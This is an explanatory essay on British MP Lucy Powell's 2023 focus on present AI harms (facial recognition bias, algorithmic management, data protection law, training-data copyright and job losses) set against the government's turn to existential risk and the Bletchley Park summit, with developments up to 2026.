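# Lucy Powell on present AI harms and the existential-risk debate of 2023

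## Powell's role and the case for putting extreme risk first

Lucy Powell is a British Labour politician who was Shadow Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport from 29 November 2021 to 4 September 2023. In that post she questioned the government and spoke for the opposition on digital policy as artificial intelligence (AI) became a leading subject of British politics in 2023. She has since served as Leader of the House of Commons and has been Labour's deputy leader since October 2025. She became Education Secretary in July 2026, as Times Higher Education reported in *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026).

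Powell's comments on AI in 2023 focused on harm that the technology was already causing or would soon cause: bias, discrimination, surveillance, the unaccountable use of data and the loss of work. That summer, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and the heads of the leading AI companies were talking about threats to human survival. They had adopted this language quickly. At the end of March, government policy was still to leave AI to Britain's existing regulators.

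### The terms of the debate

Present harms, also called near-term harms, are harms that AI systems already cause or will soon cause to identifiable people, such as an unfair decision, intrusive monitoring or a lost job. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many risks fall between the two. An engineered disease that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential by this definition, and much of what British officials worried about in 2023 fell into this middle category.

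A large language model is an AI model that learns from vast amounts of text to produce and process language. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, runs on one. At the first hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry, Ben Brooks of Stability AI explained that such models analyse hundreds of billions or trillions of words and develop a general ability to read and write, without storing the texts. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, warned that people expect a computer to be right because it works by logic, but that a system that learns from human data will make mistakes that come from the data.

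Large language models are the main example of foundation models, the large general models on which companies build many products. In a parliamentary briefing, the House of Lords Library (2023) singled out their ability to apply what they have learnt in one situation to tasks they were not trained for. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Artificial general intelligence would be a system able to do any intellectual task a human can, which the Library said had not yet been achieved. One proposed test was whether a system could learn ordinary jobs, from library assistant to roofer.

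Older and simpler software also matters to the argument about present harms. In automated decision-making, software makes decisions about a person with no meaningful human involvement. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers.

### The white paper of March 2023

The government published its plan on 29 March 2023 as a white paper, a formal statement of proposed policy, titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023). Ministers proposed no new law at first and no new AI regulator. Existing bodies, such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, would each apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. The principles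 had no legal force, but ministers expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to them later. They were willing to drop that requirement if the voluntary version seemed to work.

The scheme, at least on paper, addressed present harms by regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A chatbot poses different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice, so people who know each field should judge those risks. In one of the white paper's examples, a fictional recruitment firm shortlists job applicants with software that may discriminate against groups employers have passed over before. Regulators would issue joint guidance telling the firm how to look for bias and let applicants challenge a result.

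It suited foundation models much less well, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology admitted. Large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, although a defect in one model could quickly spread to every product adapted from it. The department still thought specific action on foundation models "premature" and considered it too soon to decide who should be liable when they did harm. The closest it came to controlling the models themselves was to suggest that government might monitor the computing power developers use in training, perhaps with compulsory reporting above a certain size.

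The document already covered existential risk. A new central team would watch for "high impact but low probability" dangers, including existential risks from artificial general intelligence and biological risks involving AI. Ministers therefore knew about the subject before May, but over the following weeks they changed how much priority they gave it.

### From the May meeting to Bletchley Park

On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The statement still described the March white paper as the basis of British policy. It also gave a safety role to the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with an initial £100 million. In March the department had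 described the taskforce's job as building British capability and harnessing the technology's benefits.

Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three companies Sunak had met all signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in computer science. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged that the leaders of Meta did not sign. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion".

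Matt Clifford's warning followed on 5 June. Clifford was advising Sunak on the taskforce and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of research. The Irish Times, in *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons within two years* (2023), reported him as telling the broadcaster TalkTV that AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans" in two years' time. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years warns Sunak adviser* gives a fuller quotation with a narrower claim, that biological weapons and cyber-attacks could kill "many humans – not all humans", given where he expected models to be in two years. He placed the idea of AI overtaking human intelligence in that time at the "bullish end of the spectrum". After the interview he wrote on Twitter that the short-term and long-term risks were both real but that opinion varied widely.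 *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns* (IET), in the Institution of Engineering and Technology's magazine, noted his complaint that the two-year headlines did not reflect his views. Fox News reported the interview alongside Powell's proposal, made the same day, that companies should need a licence to build large language models.

The *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023), given on 12 June, was mostly a pitch to investors, but Sunak also told them that the pioneers of AI were warning of dangers to "our values and freedoms" and of "the most extreme risks of all". He now counted the taskforce's £100 million as money for AI safety, more than any other government was spending. The three companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety research, and Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety that year.

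In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked how this fitted with the white paper, and why regulation was voluntary if unregulated AI threatened humanity. He wanted to know whether "a screeching U-turn" was coming, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 26th June 2023* (2023), a republished record of the day's business. A month later he complained that the Prime Minister "seems to oscillate between various narratives" (*Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2023). The minister replied that day that the central monitoring functions planned in March would also cover existential and biological risks, and that officials were speeding up work on them (*Monday 24th July 2023*, Parallel Parliament, 2023). The government did not make a U-turn; it kept the March scheme and developed the new safety effort alongside it.

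The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Clifford, who had helped to organise it as the Prime Minister's representative, described it to MPs the following week in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) hearing. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI and agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, chaired by Bengio. Nine companies agreed with a smaller group of governments to allow their next models to be tested for the most extreme risks before release. None of this was binding, and Clifford told the committee that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with a promise of funding at the same level until the end of the decade.

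### The argument for putting extreme risk first

The case for putting extreme risk first starts with irreversibility. Regulators ordinarily learn from failures, as when a rejected job applicant complains and a regulator investigates and improves the guidance. The white paper relied on this process, since ministers planned to monitor the voluntary scheme and adjust it, but extinction would leave nobody to make adjustments. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, compared the risk to pandemics, which the public had hardly thought about before COVID-19, and argued that institutions and guardrails had to be in place before the danger arrived. At Bletchley, opponents of open-source models, which developers publish in full for anyone to use, made a smaller version of the same argument. They said that a dangerous model could never be recalled once it was public.

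Irreversibility alone would justify caution about almost any powerful technology, but those who held this view thought AI was urgent because it was advancing so quickly. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, told the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee in September that the computing power used for a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years, or more than sixfold a year. He thought a further millionfold increase was possible within the next decade. By his figures, investment in companies trying to build super-intelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion over the past decade, and he described "a race" between companies and between countries. Asked whether AI was overhyped or underhyped, Hogarth said underhyped, because people do not naturally think in exponentials.

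Computing power is an input, though, and does not directly show what a model will be able to do. Clifford conceded this to MPs and used it to argue that somebody outside the companies should examine new models before the public got access. More investment reliably produced more capable systems, he said, but not even their creators could tell in advance what the new capabilities would be. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and Clifford expected the models of 2024 to cost between 10 and 100 times as much. Brooks, at the Lords hearing, also expected language models to improve, but he thought the talk of an arms race left out a wave of work by small firms and independent developers, which might matter as much for how AI spread through the economy.

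The case also included the problem of control. Fox News quoted Clifford as saying that if people create an intelligence greater than their own and "we don't know how to control it", all sorts of risks follow. He compared the system that the signatories of the extinction statement had in mind to a new species. His conditional claim is hard to dispute, and the government had already acknowledged some of the ignorance behind it. In March the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had written that researchers had no consensus on how foundation models worked, what risks they posed or even how much they could do. But this doesn't establish how likely anyone was to build such a system, or when. Neither the extinction statement nor Sunak's speech gave a figure for the likelihood. In 2023 this was the least settled part of the case, and its proponents responded to the uncertainty by calling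 for research and testing.

Their last point concerned who would do the testing. The government itself admitted that many regulators lacked technical expertise in AI and that none had charge of the models as such. The companies tested their own products, and OpenAI had spent six months on GPT-4. Clifford saw two limits to self-testing. A private company does not know enough about the most serious biological and cyber threats to test for them properly, and OpenAI had been able to take its time because it had no serious rival. With competitors, it would lose sales for every month it spent testing. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with him, used Sunak's phrase about companies "marking their own homework". Time was also short. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the Lords that "we do not have 12 years", the time that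 had passed between the first birth by in vitro fertilisation and the law that governed the technique.

The people who made this case also raised concerns other than extinction. The May statement named disinformation and national security first. Hendrycks listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks, and his organisation's press release called it crucial to address the harm that people around the world already felt from AI. The Commons science and technology committee's interim report set an "existential challenge" beside others about jobs and legal liability, according to *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI*, a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

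Clifford went further than most when he agreed with the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. He also rejected the division of risks into long-term and short-term, saying that twelve months was already a long time in AI. In a demonstration of bias at Bletchley, government researchers showed that a language model gave less ambitious advice when cues in the question suggested that the person asking was working class. However, Clifford also told the MPs that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that governments still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects were safety issues at all.

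## Bias, discrimination and surveillance

In a June 2023 interview with the Guardian, Powell proposed licences for large language models and listed "bias, discrimination, surveillance" as concerns. She said the technology could have "a lot of unintended consequences". According to Fox News, she preferred regulating how companies developed AI to banning particular tools, as the European Union had moved to do with facial recognition.

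She had set out the reasoning behind the list seven weeks earlier, in a Commons speech on 17 April recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2023). MPs were debating the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, the government's plan to loosen the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law Britain had kept after Brexit. Powell did not oppose the bill's aims. She welcomed simpler rules for small firms and easier data sharing between public services, and praised Greater Manchester for linking records to improve its early-years services. But she complained that ministers saw data only as a matter of individual privacy, and were weakening privacy rights as well.

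### Unequal errors

Powell's main example of bias was facial recognition "trained on mostly white faces", which she said was more likely to misidentify a black face. Such a program converts each photograph into a string of numbers and scores how alike two strings are. In training, developers adjust it until pictures of the same person score high and pictures of different people score low. If few of the training faces come from one group, the program learns less well to tell members of that group apart, and may give two strangers from it a high score. Whoever uses the program sets the score above which it reports a possible match, and pairs of strangers from that group exceed it more often, even if nobody intends this. Rebecca Long Bailey, another Labour MP, had interrupted the speech to argue that automated decisions repeat whatever bias is in their data, and Powell said the same of chatbots.

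Official evidence on her example arrived in December 2025. The Home Office had asked the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the program that police use to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, comparing images from sources such as CCTV and phones with about 19 million custody photographs.

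For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers and used a facial recognition program to search for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. When the volunteer's picture was in the database, the program ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, with almost no errors for any ethnic group. Results differed between ethnic groups when the volunteer was not in the database and the program should have returned no match.

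Suppose police make 10,000 searches for white suspects and 10,000 for Black suspects, none of whom has a picture in the database. Any match is then false. The laboratory's error rates would give these results:

| Threshold | White suspects: searches with a false match | Black suspects: searches with a false match | Genuine matches found when the person is in the database (all groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
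| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 60 | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 550 | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 240 | 2,370 | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 1,160 | 5,100 | 99.8% |

At a setting of 0.80, the Black group had almost 140 times as many false matches as the white group. At 0.75 the gap was only tenfold, but both groups had more false matches, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to harm. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the program missed about one in twelve genuine matches. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers at that setting and 87% of the Black volunteers.

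Powell was right about the outcome, but the cause is less certain because the laboratory did not examine the training data. At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a difference that a general shortage of Black faces in that data would not explain. The figure for Black women is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points from 60 volunteers, but a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

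A false match can make a suspect of someone whose custody photograph is already in the database. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person police are looking for, so the choice of whom to search for also affects who is falsely matched. The laboratory recalculated its results at the 0.70 threshold, replacing an even mix of searches with one that mirrored arrests. Black women's share of the false top matches fell from 37% to 9%, and white men's rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does.

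Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cites documents showing that the National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The bias may have been "unintended" when it got into the software, but the choice to go back to the old setting can hardly be called that. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, heard about the problem only the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the Home Office.

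The Home Office defended the searches by pointing to human checks. A trained operator and then an investigating officer check each possible match, and they must find other evidence before acting. As of November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, although nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match. A year later the police inspectorate found the checks unreliable. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage.

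Better software can remove much of the gap. Police were using version 5.5 of a Cognitec product that had reached version 5.9, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades had "significantly minimized bias" (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia, which forces will be able to use from 2027. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds at which the new program made no errors for any group on the same mostly good-quality photographs. Differences reappeared at a much stricter setting, where it found 95% of Black men but 90% of Black women.

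### Live cameras

In April 2023 Powell discussed facial recognition as a problem of bias and used the word "surveillance" only for the workplace. Police have since used live facial recognition much more, with cameras comparing the face of everyone who walks past against a watchlist. Even a perfectly accurate system scans many people who are not suspected of anything.

Bias is still a concern with live facial recognition. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found the system fair at a threshold of 55 and unfair at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000 faces. At 55, it gives an estimate of one false alert for every 5,700 people who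 passed the camera and were not on the list. But only three volunteers, none of them white, set off a false alert at that setting, even with a watchlist ten times as large. Three people are too few to show whether the system is biased at that setting.

The Labour government has accepted that the law needs to change. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, ministers promised compulsory independent tests for bias, a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force, and a law limiting live facial recognition to places where officers believe wanted people could be. They are also tripling the number of camera vans, and credit a six-month pilot in Croydon with 173 arrests.

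### Management by software

Powell's account of surveillance at work covered recruitment by AI and software that assigns roles, allocates holidays and judges performance. In a warehouse, for example, scanners might log how quickly each worker packs, and a program might turn the log into a score. A low score could lead to a warning or, eventually, dismissal, even if it was wrong, perhaps because the worker had heavier boxes that week. A worker who doesn't know the score exists can't challenge it, which Powell thought especially serious because employers already hold most of the power. She also called intrusive monitoring "a harm in itself", whether or not it leads to a bad decision. She gave another speech about workers that July.

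*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on a survey for the OECD of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Such software was already in common use in most of the six countries. Managers often thought it improved their decisions, but they also worried that it was unclear who was accountable, that the software's logic was hard to follow, and that it did too little to protect workers' health.

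If managers have trouble following the software's logic, a worker who has been told about a rating may still be unable to contest it, so Powell's remedy of transparency may not go far enough. However, the survey left out Britain and recorded the views of managers, so it cannot show how many workers are unaware that software is rating them, or how often a bad rating leads to someone losing a job.

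### Harms to groups

Powell told MPs that the bill's main problem was what it left out. Companies pool data from many people, look for patterns and use them to predict or influence behaviour across a population. She mentioned Netflix recommendations, the monitoring of Covid outbreaks, and surge pricing for concert and sports tickets.

Privacy rights give people some control over their own data, but companies can also use patterns in other people's data to make decisions about them. A ticket seller might learn from a million past sales that people who log on late at night will pay more. It could then charge a new customer more for logging on at midnight, despite having no history on that customer. Asking to see or delete personal data would not change the price. The "debacle of the exam algorithms", which Powell cited as a reason for public distrust, involved a similar problem. When the pandemic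 led to exams being cancelled in 2020, England's exam regulator set A-level grades with a model that used each school's past results. Strong pupils at schools with weak records could lose marks because of how earlier pupils had done.

The police tests support her on this point. A person wrongly returned as a suspect in a database search may never find out. Even if they did, they could not tell from one error that the program made such errors more often for Black women. Testers could see the pattern only by running thousands of searches and sorting the results by ethnicity and sex.

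As well as following data protection law, public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality in their work, and the Home Office cited this duty when it published the results. Powell asked who is responsible when the use of data harms "certain groups or society as a whole", but she did not propose a specific rule in the speech to settle the question. She suggested opening up data, partly so that outsiders could see how companies were using algorithms.

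### The 2023 bill and Labour's 2025 Act

Powell also objected to the bill's changes to existing rights. Anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, which is one way workers can find out they are being monitored. The bill would have made it easier for organisations to refuse such requests as "excessive or vexatious". She said that data protection impact assessments, which set out a project's risks before it starts, would no longer be required, and that protections against automated decisions were weakening.

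Under the GDPR, an organisation could let software alone make a significant decision about a person only if the person explicitly agreed, a contract made it necessary or another law authorised it. The bill would have allowed most such decisions and relied on safeguards for the people affected. Long Bailey warned, and Powell agreed, that ministers would also be able to decide whether meaningful human involvement was required, using "Henry VIII powers", which let them change an Act without passing a new one.

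Julia Lopez, the minister who opened the debate, had already answered some of these points. She argued in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023) that the GDPR kept people busy with paperwork that did little for privacy, and she cited a finding that 81% of European publishers were unknowingly breaking it. The bill would save small firms nearly £90 million a year. Powell overstated the change to impact assessments, because organisations would still have to assess the risks of high-risk processing. The GDPR already required impact assessments only in high-risk cases, and the dispute was about how thorough they had to be.

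Paul Scully, closing for the government, gave the example of a person refused a loan by software, who would be able to contest the decision and ask for a human to review it (Parallel Parliament, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate*, 2023). Ministers also planned separate regulations to let organisations process sensitive personal data in order to find and correct bias. This answered part of Powell's case well, since a lender that does not know its customers' ethnicity will struggle to discover that its software treats ethnic groups differently. The right to a review is weaker protection because it helps only people who have already received a bad decision and have the time to fight it.

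The bill passed the Commons but never became law. Its last committee sitting in the Lords was on 24 April 2024, the final event listed in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill 2022-23*. Sunak then called a general election, and the parliamentary session ended before the bill could go further.

Labour won that election and passed its own law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act left out the "vexatious" test for access requests and kept impact assessments as they were, as Powell had wanted. But Labour largely adopted the Conservative plan on automated decisions. Organisations may now let software alone make most significant decisions, but they must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. The older, stricter approach survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.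 Ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, much as Long Bailey had feared. Powell was in the cabinet as Leader of the House of Commons when the Act passed.

These safeguards apply only when no human is meaningfully involved. If a manager properly reviews a low rating before issuing a warning, the safeguards do not cover the decision, even if the manager does not fully understand the software that produced the rating.

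## Training data and jobs

In June 2023 Powell turned from the rights she had defended in the April debate, which concerned decisions about people, to how AI models are built. She told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that large language models were powerful and expensive to develop, yet there was "no accountability or auditing or understanding" of how companies built them or "whose data they are built [on]". She wanted a new regulator, with power to license the models, to examine them before release so that it could catch problems such as copyright violations and algorithmic discrimination before they affected the public.

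### How developers train a model on collected text

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a language model is trained. A developer collects billions of pieces of text, such as web pages and computer code, removes duplicates and filters out harmful or poor material. Software then splits the text into words or parts of words and represents each as a number. In the first and largest stage of training, the model is given the start of a sentence and predicts the next word. After each attempt, the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. Later, people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant like ChatGPT.

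The finished model does not store its training texts, so it is hard to tell from the model whose writing was used, although it may occasionally reproduce a passage word for word. An inspector would need the developer's records of the texts collected.

Powell's phrase "whose data" covers consent, copyright and transparency, and a developer can satisfy one without satisfying the others. Training a model on a novel found online involves copying the book, and the copyright owner controls copying unless the law makes an exception. British law has exceptions for temporary copies and for data mining in non-commercial research. American developers rely on "fair use", a defence that courts assess case by case. By March 2026 more than 70 copyright cases over AI had reportedly begun in the United States, most of them involving fair use.

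A developer can sometimes train on a novel without the novelist's consent. A publisher that owns the rights could sell the developer a licence against the novelist's wishes, and where a copyright exception applies, the developer needs nobody's permission. The novelist can't object, sue or negotiate a fee without knowing that the book was in the training data. But disclosure alone brings no payment, and if an exception covers the copying, the novelist has no claim.

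Inspection before release could have offered only limited protection for copyright. Copying is governed by the law of the country where it happens, and developers often train their models in countries with permissive rules. A British inspector might establish exactly whose data a company had used and still find no breach of British copyright.

Inspectors could also want the records for other reasons. In January 2026 Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee, raised reports that people had used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make intimate images of women and children without their consent. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026), she described an emerging view that nobody can fully assess the risk of such outputs without detailed information about the training data. Powell made a similar point in 2023, when she said she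 expected the same inspection to catch discrimination as well as copyright violations.

### The copyright dispute since 2022

On 28 June 2022 the Conservative government announced an exception that would have allowed anyone to mine copyright works for any purpose, including commercial AI. George Freeman, the minister responsible for intellectual property, told the Commons on 1 February 2023 that the plan would not go ahead (Managing IP, *UK government bins UKIPO’s flagship AI reforms*). In May he promised that ministers would work with developers and rights holders on a code of practice by the summer (Parallel Parliament, *Copyright*, 2023). Powell gave her interview while that code was pending. Developers and rights holders never agreed on one, and the government gave up on it in early 2024.

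Labour reopened the question in December 2024, when Powell was in the cabinet. Its consultation offered four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception, or create an exception that rights holders could opt out of, with transparency rules. Ministers preferred the opt-out, but most of the 11,520 responses rejected it. Many responses followed template letters from campaigns, so the total is a poor measure of public opinion. It is more telling that some AI companies and researchers also disliked the plan, because they thought it more restrictive than the rules in competing countries.

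By January 2026 ministers had largely abandoned the proposed copyright exception with an opt-out. Lisa Nandy, then Culture Secretary, told the Communications and Digital Committee that it had been "a mistake to start with a preferred model" and that the government had no workable opt-out to propose. Oliver Ilott, a senior official, explained some of the difficulties. A difficult opt-out burdens artists who work alone, but if opting out is very easy, everyone may do it, which defeats the purpose of the exception. And if a blogger reviews a novel and quotes a paragraph, nothing in the web page marks that paragraph as the novelist's, so a developer's software can't detect that the novelist's opt-out applies to it.

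In March the committee recommended ruling out the exception and making developers disclose their training data in more detail than the EU requires, according to *AI and copyright* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The government replied on 18 March that an exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred option, though it did not rule one out, and that it would not change copyright law until it was confident the change would work. It agreed that more transparency would help rights holders, but proposed only to develop "best practice" with industry and monitor the effect of other countries' rules. Nandy had been firmer in January, saying that industry could not bring in transparency requirements without the government.

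Little changed over the following months. In the petition *Protect creators' rights*, Edward Phelan called for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyright works they train on. The petition passed 10,000 signatures, and ministers responded in August that they were still considering whether there should be such a requirement. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture and media committee, wrote to the creative industries minister that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it intended to take. She also asked which minister was now responsible for the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

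The courts have not settled it either. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over its image generator but dropped many of its most important claims at trial (DLA Piper, 2026). The High Court ruled on the rest in November 2025 and rejected Getty's claim that Stability had infringed its copyright in Britain. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal a year later, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* warned against expecting a complete answer from the appeal.

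Creators have kept the protection they had when Powell spoke, and two attempts to weaken it have failed, the second by Powell's own government. Powell's actual complaint remains unresolved, because no British law makes developers say whose data they used. Auditing has progressed further. Since the Bletchley summit, some companies have let government researchers test their models, but those tests examine what a model can do and need not look at where its data came from. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October 2026 ministers proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Even if Parliament agrees, the power to inspect a company would not itself require the company to tell a novelist what it copied.

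### Powell's argument about jobs

In the same interview, Powell said she thought the jobs most at risk were low-skilled, low-paid ones in distribution, processing and call centres. Many of those jobs had come to places that had earlier lost their industry, so the same communities could suffer twice. She concluded that Britain faced a choice like the one it had faced in the 1980s, between "an active government that is prepared to intervene" and a hands-off one that would "just create losers as well as winners". She left open whether the disruption would affect the whole economy or only some sectors.

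The second step makes this argument more about places than national employment. If a call centre with 600 staff closes in a former mining town while firms in London hire 600 programmers, national employment stays the same. But few of the call-centre staff could take the new jobs, and the town's shops lose customers.

IPPR, a left-leaning think tank, lent support to the comparison in March 2024, when it wrote that unmanaged deindustrialisation had boosted growth but widened wage inequality in Britain and the United States and done lasting economic damage. It cited the Green Revolution, the spread of more productive crops in the mid-20th century, as a case where policy had managed new technology well. This history supports Powell's view that policy affects who loses. It is much weaker evidence of how many jobs AI will remove, and IPPR blamed globalisation as well as technology for the industrial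 losses.

Powell raised the theme in a speech to AI technology leaders on a Tuesday in July 2023. The speech is known from a text released in advance, so her words on the day may have differed. Tech Monitor saw a copy but did not name the event, and the New Statesman ran the same report as *Labour says government approach to AI leaves workers disadvantaged* (2023). Powell planned to say that workers could be empowered by technology or find themselves "on the wrong side of biased algorithms and robot firing", a reference to the management software she had criticised in April. She asked whether the gains would go to those who already held wealth and power, "leaving communities behind, as happened with deindustrialisation". Her proposals included Skills England, a body that would bring local and central government together with industry to improve training and fill technology vacancies. Labour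 set it up after winning power.

The speech came shortly after large employers announced plans to shrink their workforces. Tech Monitor reported that BT planned to cut up to 55,000 jobs over the next decade by using AI, and that IBM also expected a much smaller workforce. But Bright Blue, a conservative think tank, put the number of BT roles that AI would replace at 10,000. BT also expected to need fewer engineers once it had finished building its fibre network. IBM's chief executive had spoken of AI replacing roughly 7,800 back-office jobs over five years, partly by not filling posts when people left.

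### Testing the forecast

The first step in Powell's argument is the most doubtful. Researchers usually measure "exposure", the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Bright Blue cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that about 24 million British jobs were exposed to automation, far more than the low-paid jobs on Powell's list. It also cited studies suggesting that jobs requiring a degree could be the most affected, with large language models able to help with at least half the tasks in over 30% of them. This is to be expected, since the technology works with language. Call centre and clerical jobs also involve language, but a warehouse worker who lifts boxes is more at risk from robots than from language models.

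Exposure is also different from job loss. A solicitor who drafts contracts twice as fast might take on more clients, or the firm might hire fewer trainees, and the exposure figures do not show which will happen.

Call centres offer a more direct test, because Powell named them and chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. In the workforce data firm's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The firm adds that call centres had been a dependable route into office work in middle- and lower-income countries, and that this route is now narrowing.

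Powell forecast a fall, and its timing is consistent with AI being a cause, but it works out at about 2% a year, far slower than the job losses when a coalfield closes. The timing also doesn't prove that AI was responsible, because companies may have moved customers to apps and websites that have little to do with large language models, or cut back on service.

Other evidence points to growth in the countries where Western companies send this work. In *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who thought AI was "fueling" the outsourcing industry's expansion. Sellers (2026) reported in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* that the Philippine industry was still growing in August 2026, despite a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that customer support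 would be "totally gone".

These accounts can both be true, because one country can gain jobs while the world total falls. If a British company moves its call centre to Manila, the Philippines gains the jobs that a British town loses. Moving jobs does not by itself shrink the world total, so something else must explain the global fall. It makes little difference to the town whether software or a cheaper workforce took the jobs, but a claim about AI depends on which it was.

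Much larger job losses are also hard to attribute to AI. Deloitte's *Machines job destroyers or liberators* compares more than 400 types of job in Britain between 2004 and 2024 and finds that 700,000 manufacturing jobs and 600,000 secretarial jobs disappeared, which Deloitte attributes to machines. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so these jobs were not lost to the kind of AI that Powell was discussing, though the losses do show that office technology can remove a whole layer of clerical work over two decades.

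A company that attributes redundancies to AI may also have other reasons for them. Investors tend to prefer an explanation involving new technology to one involving weak sales or too much hiring. To show that AI caused the job losses, a researcher would have to compare exposed jobs with similar but less exposed ones, before and after firms adopted the technology, and account for interest rates, offshoring and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. Neither BT's plan nor the call-centre totals are based on such a comparison.

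Company announcements can also miss real job losses. A firm that stops replacing people who leave has no redundancies to announce, and the school-leaver it would have hired is not counted in layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effect on the American labour market may be showing up as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment. Vacancies can fall for many reasons, but the possibility matters for Powell's argument because call centres and clerical offices have been a common first job in the towns she had in mind.

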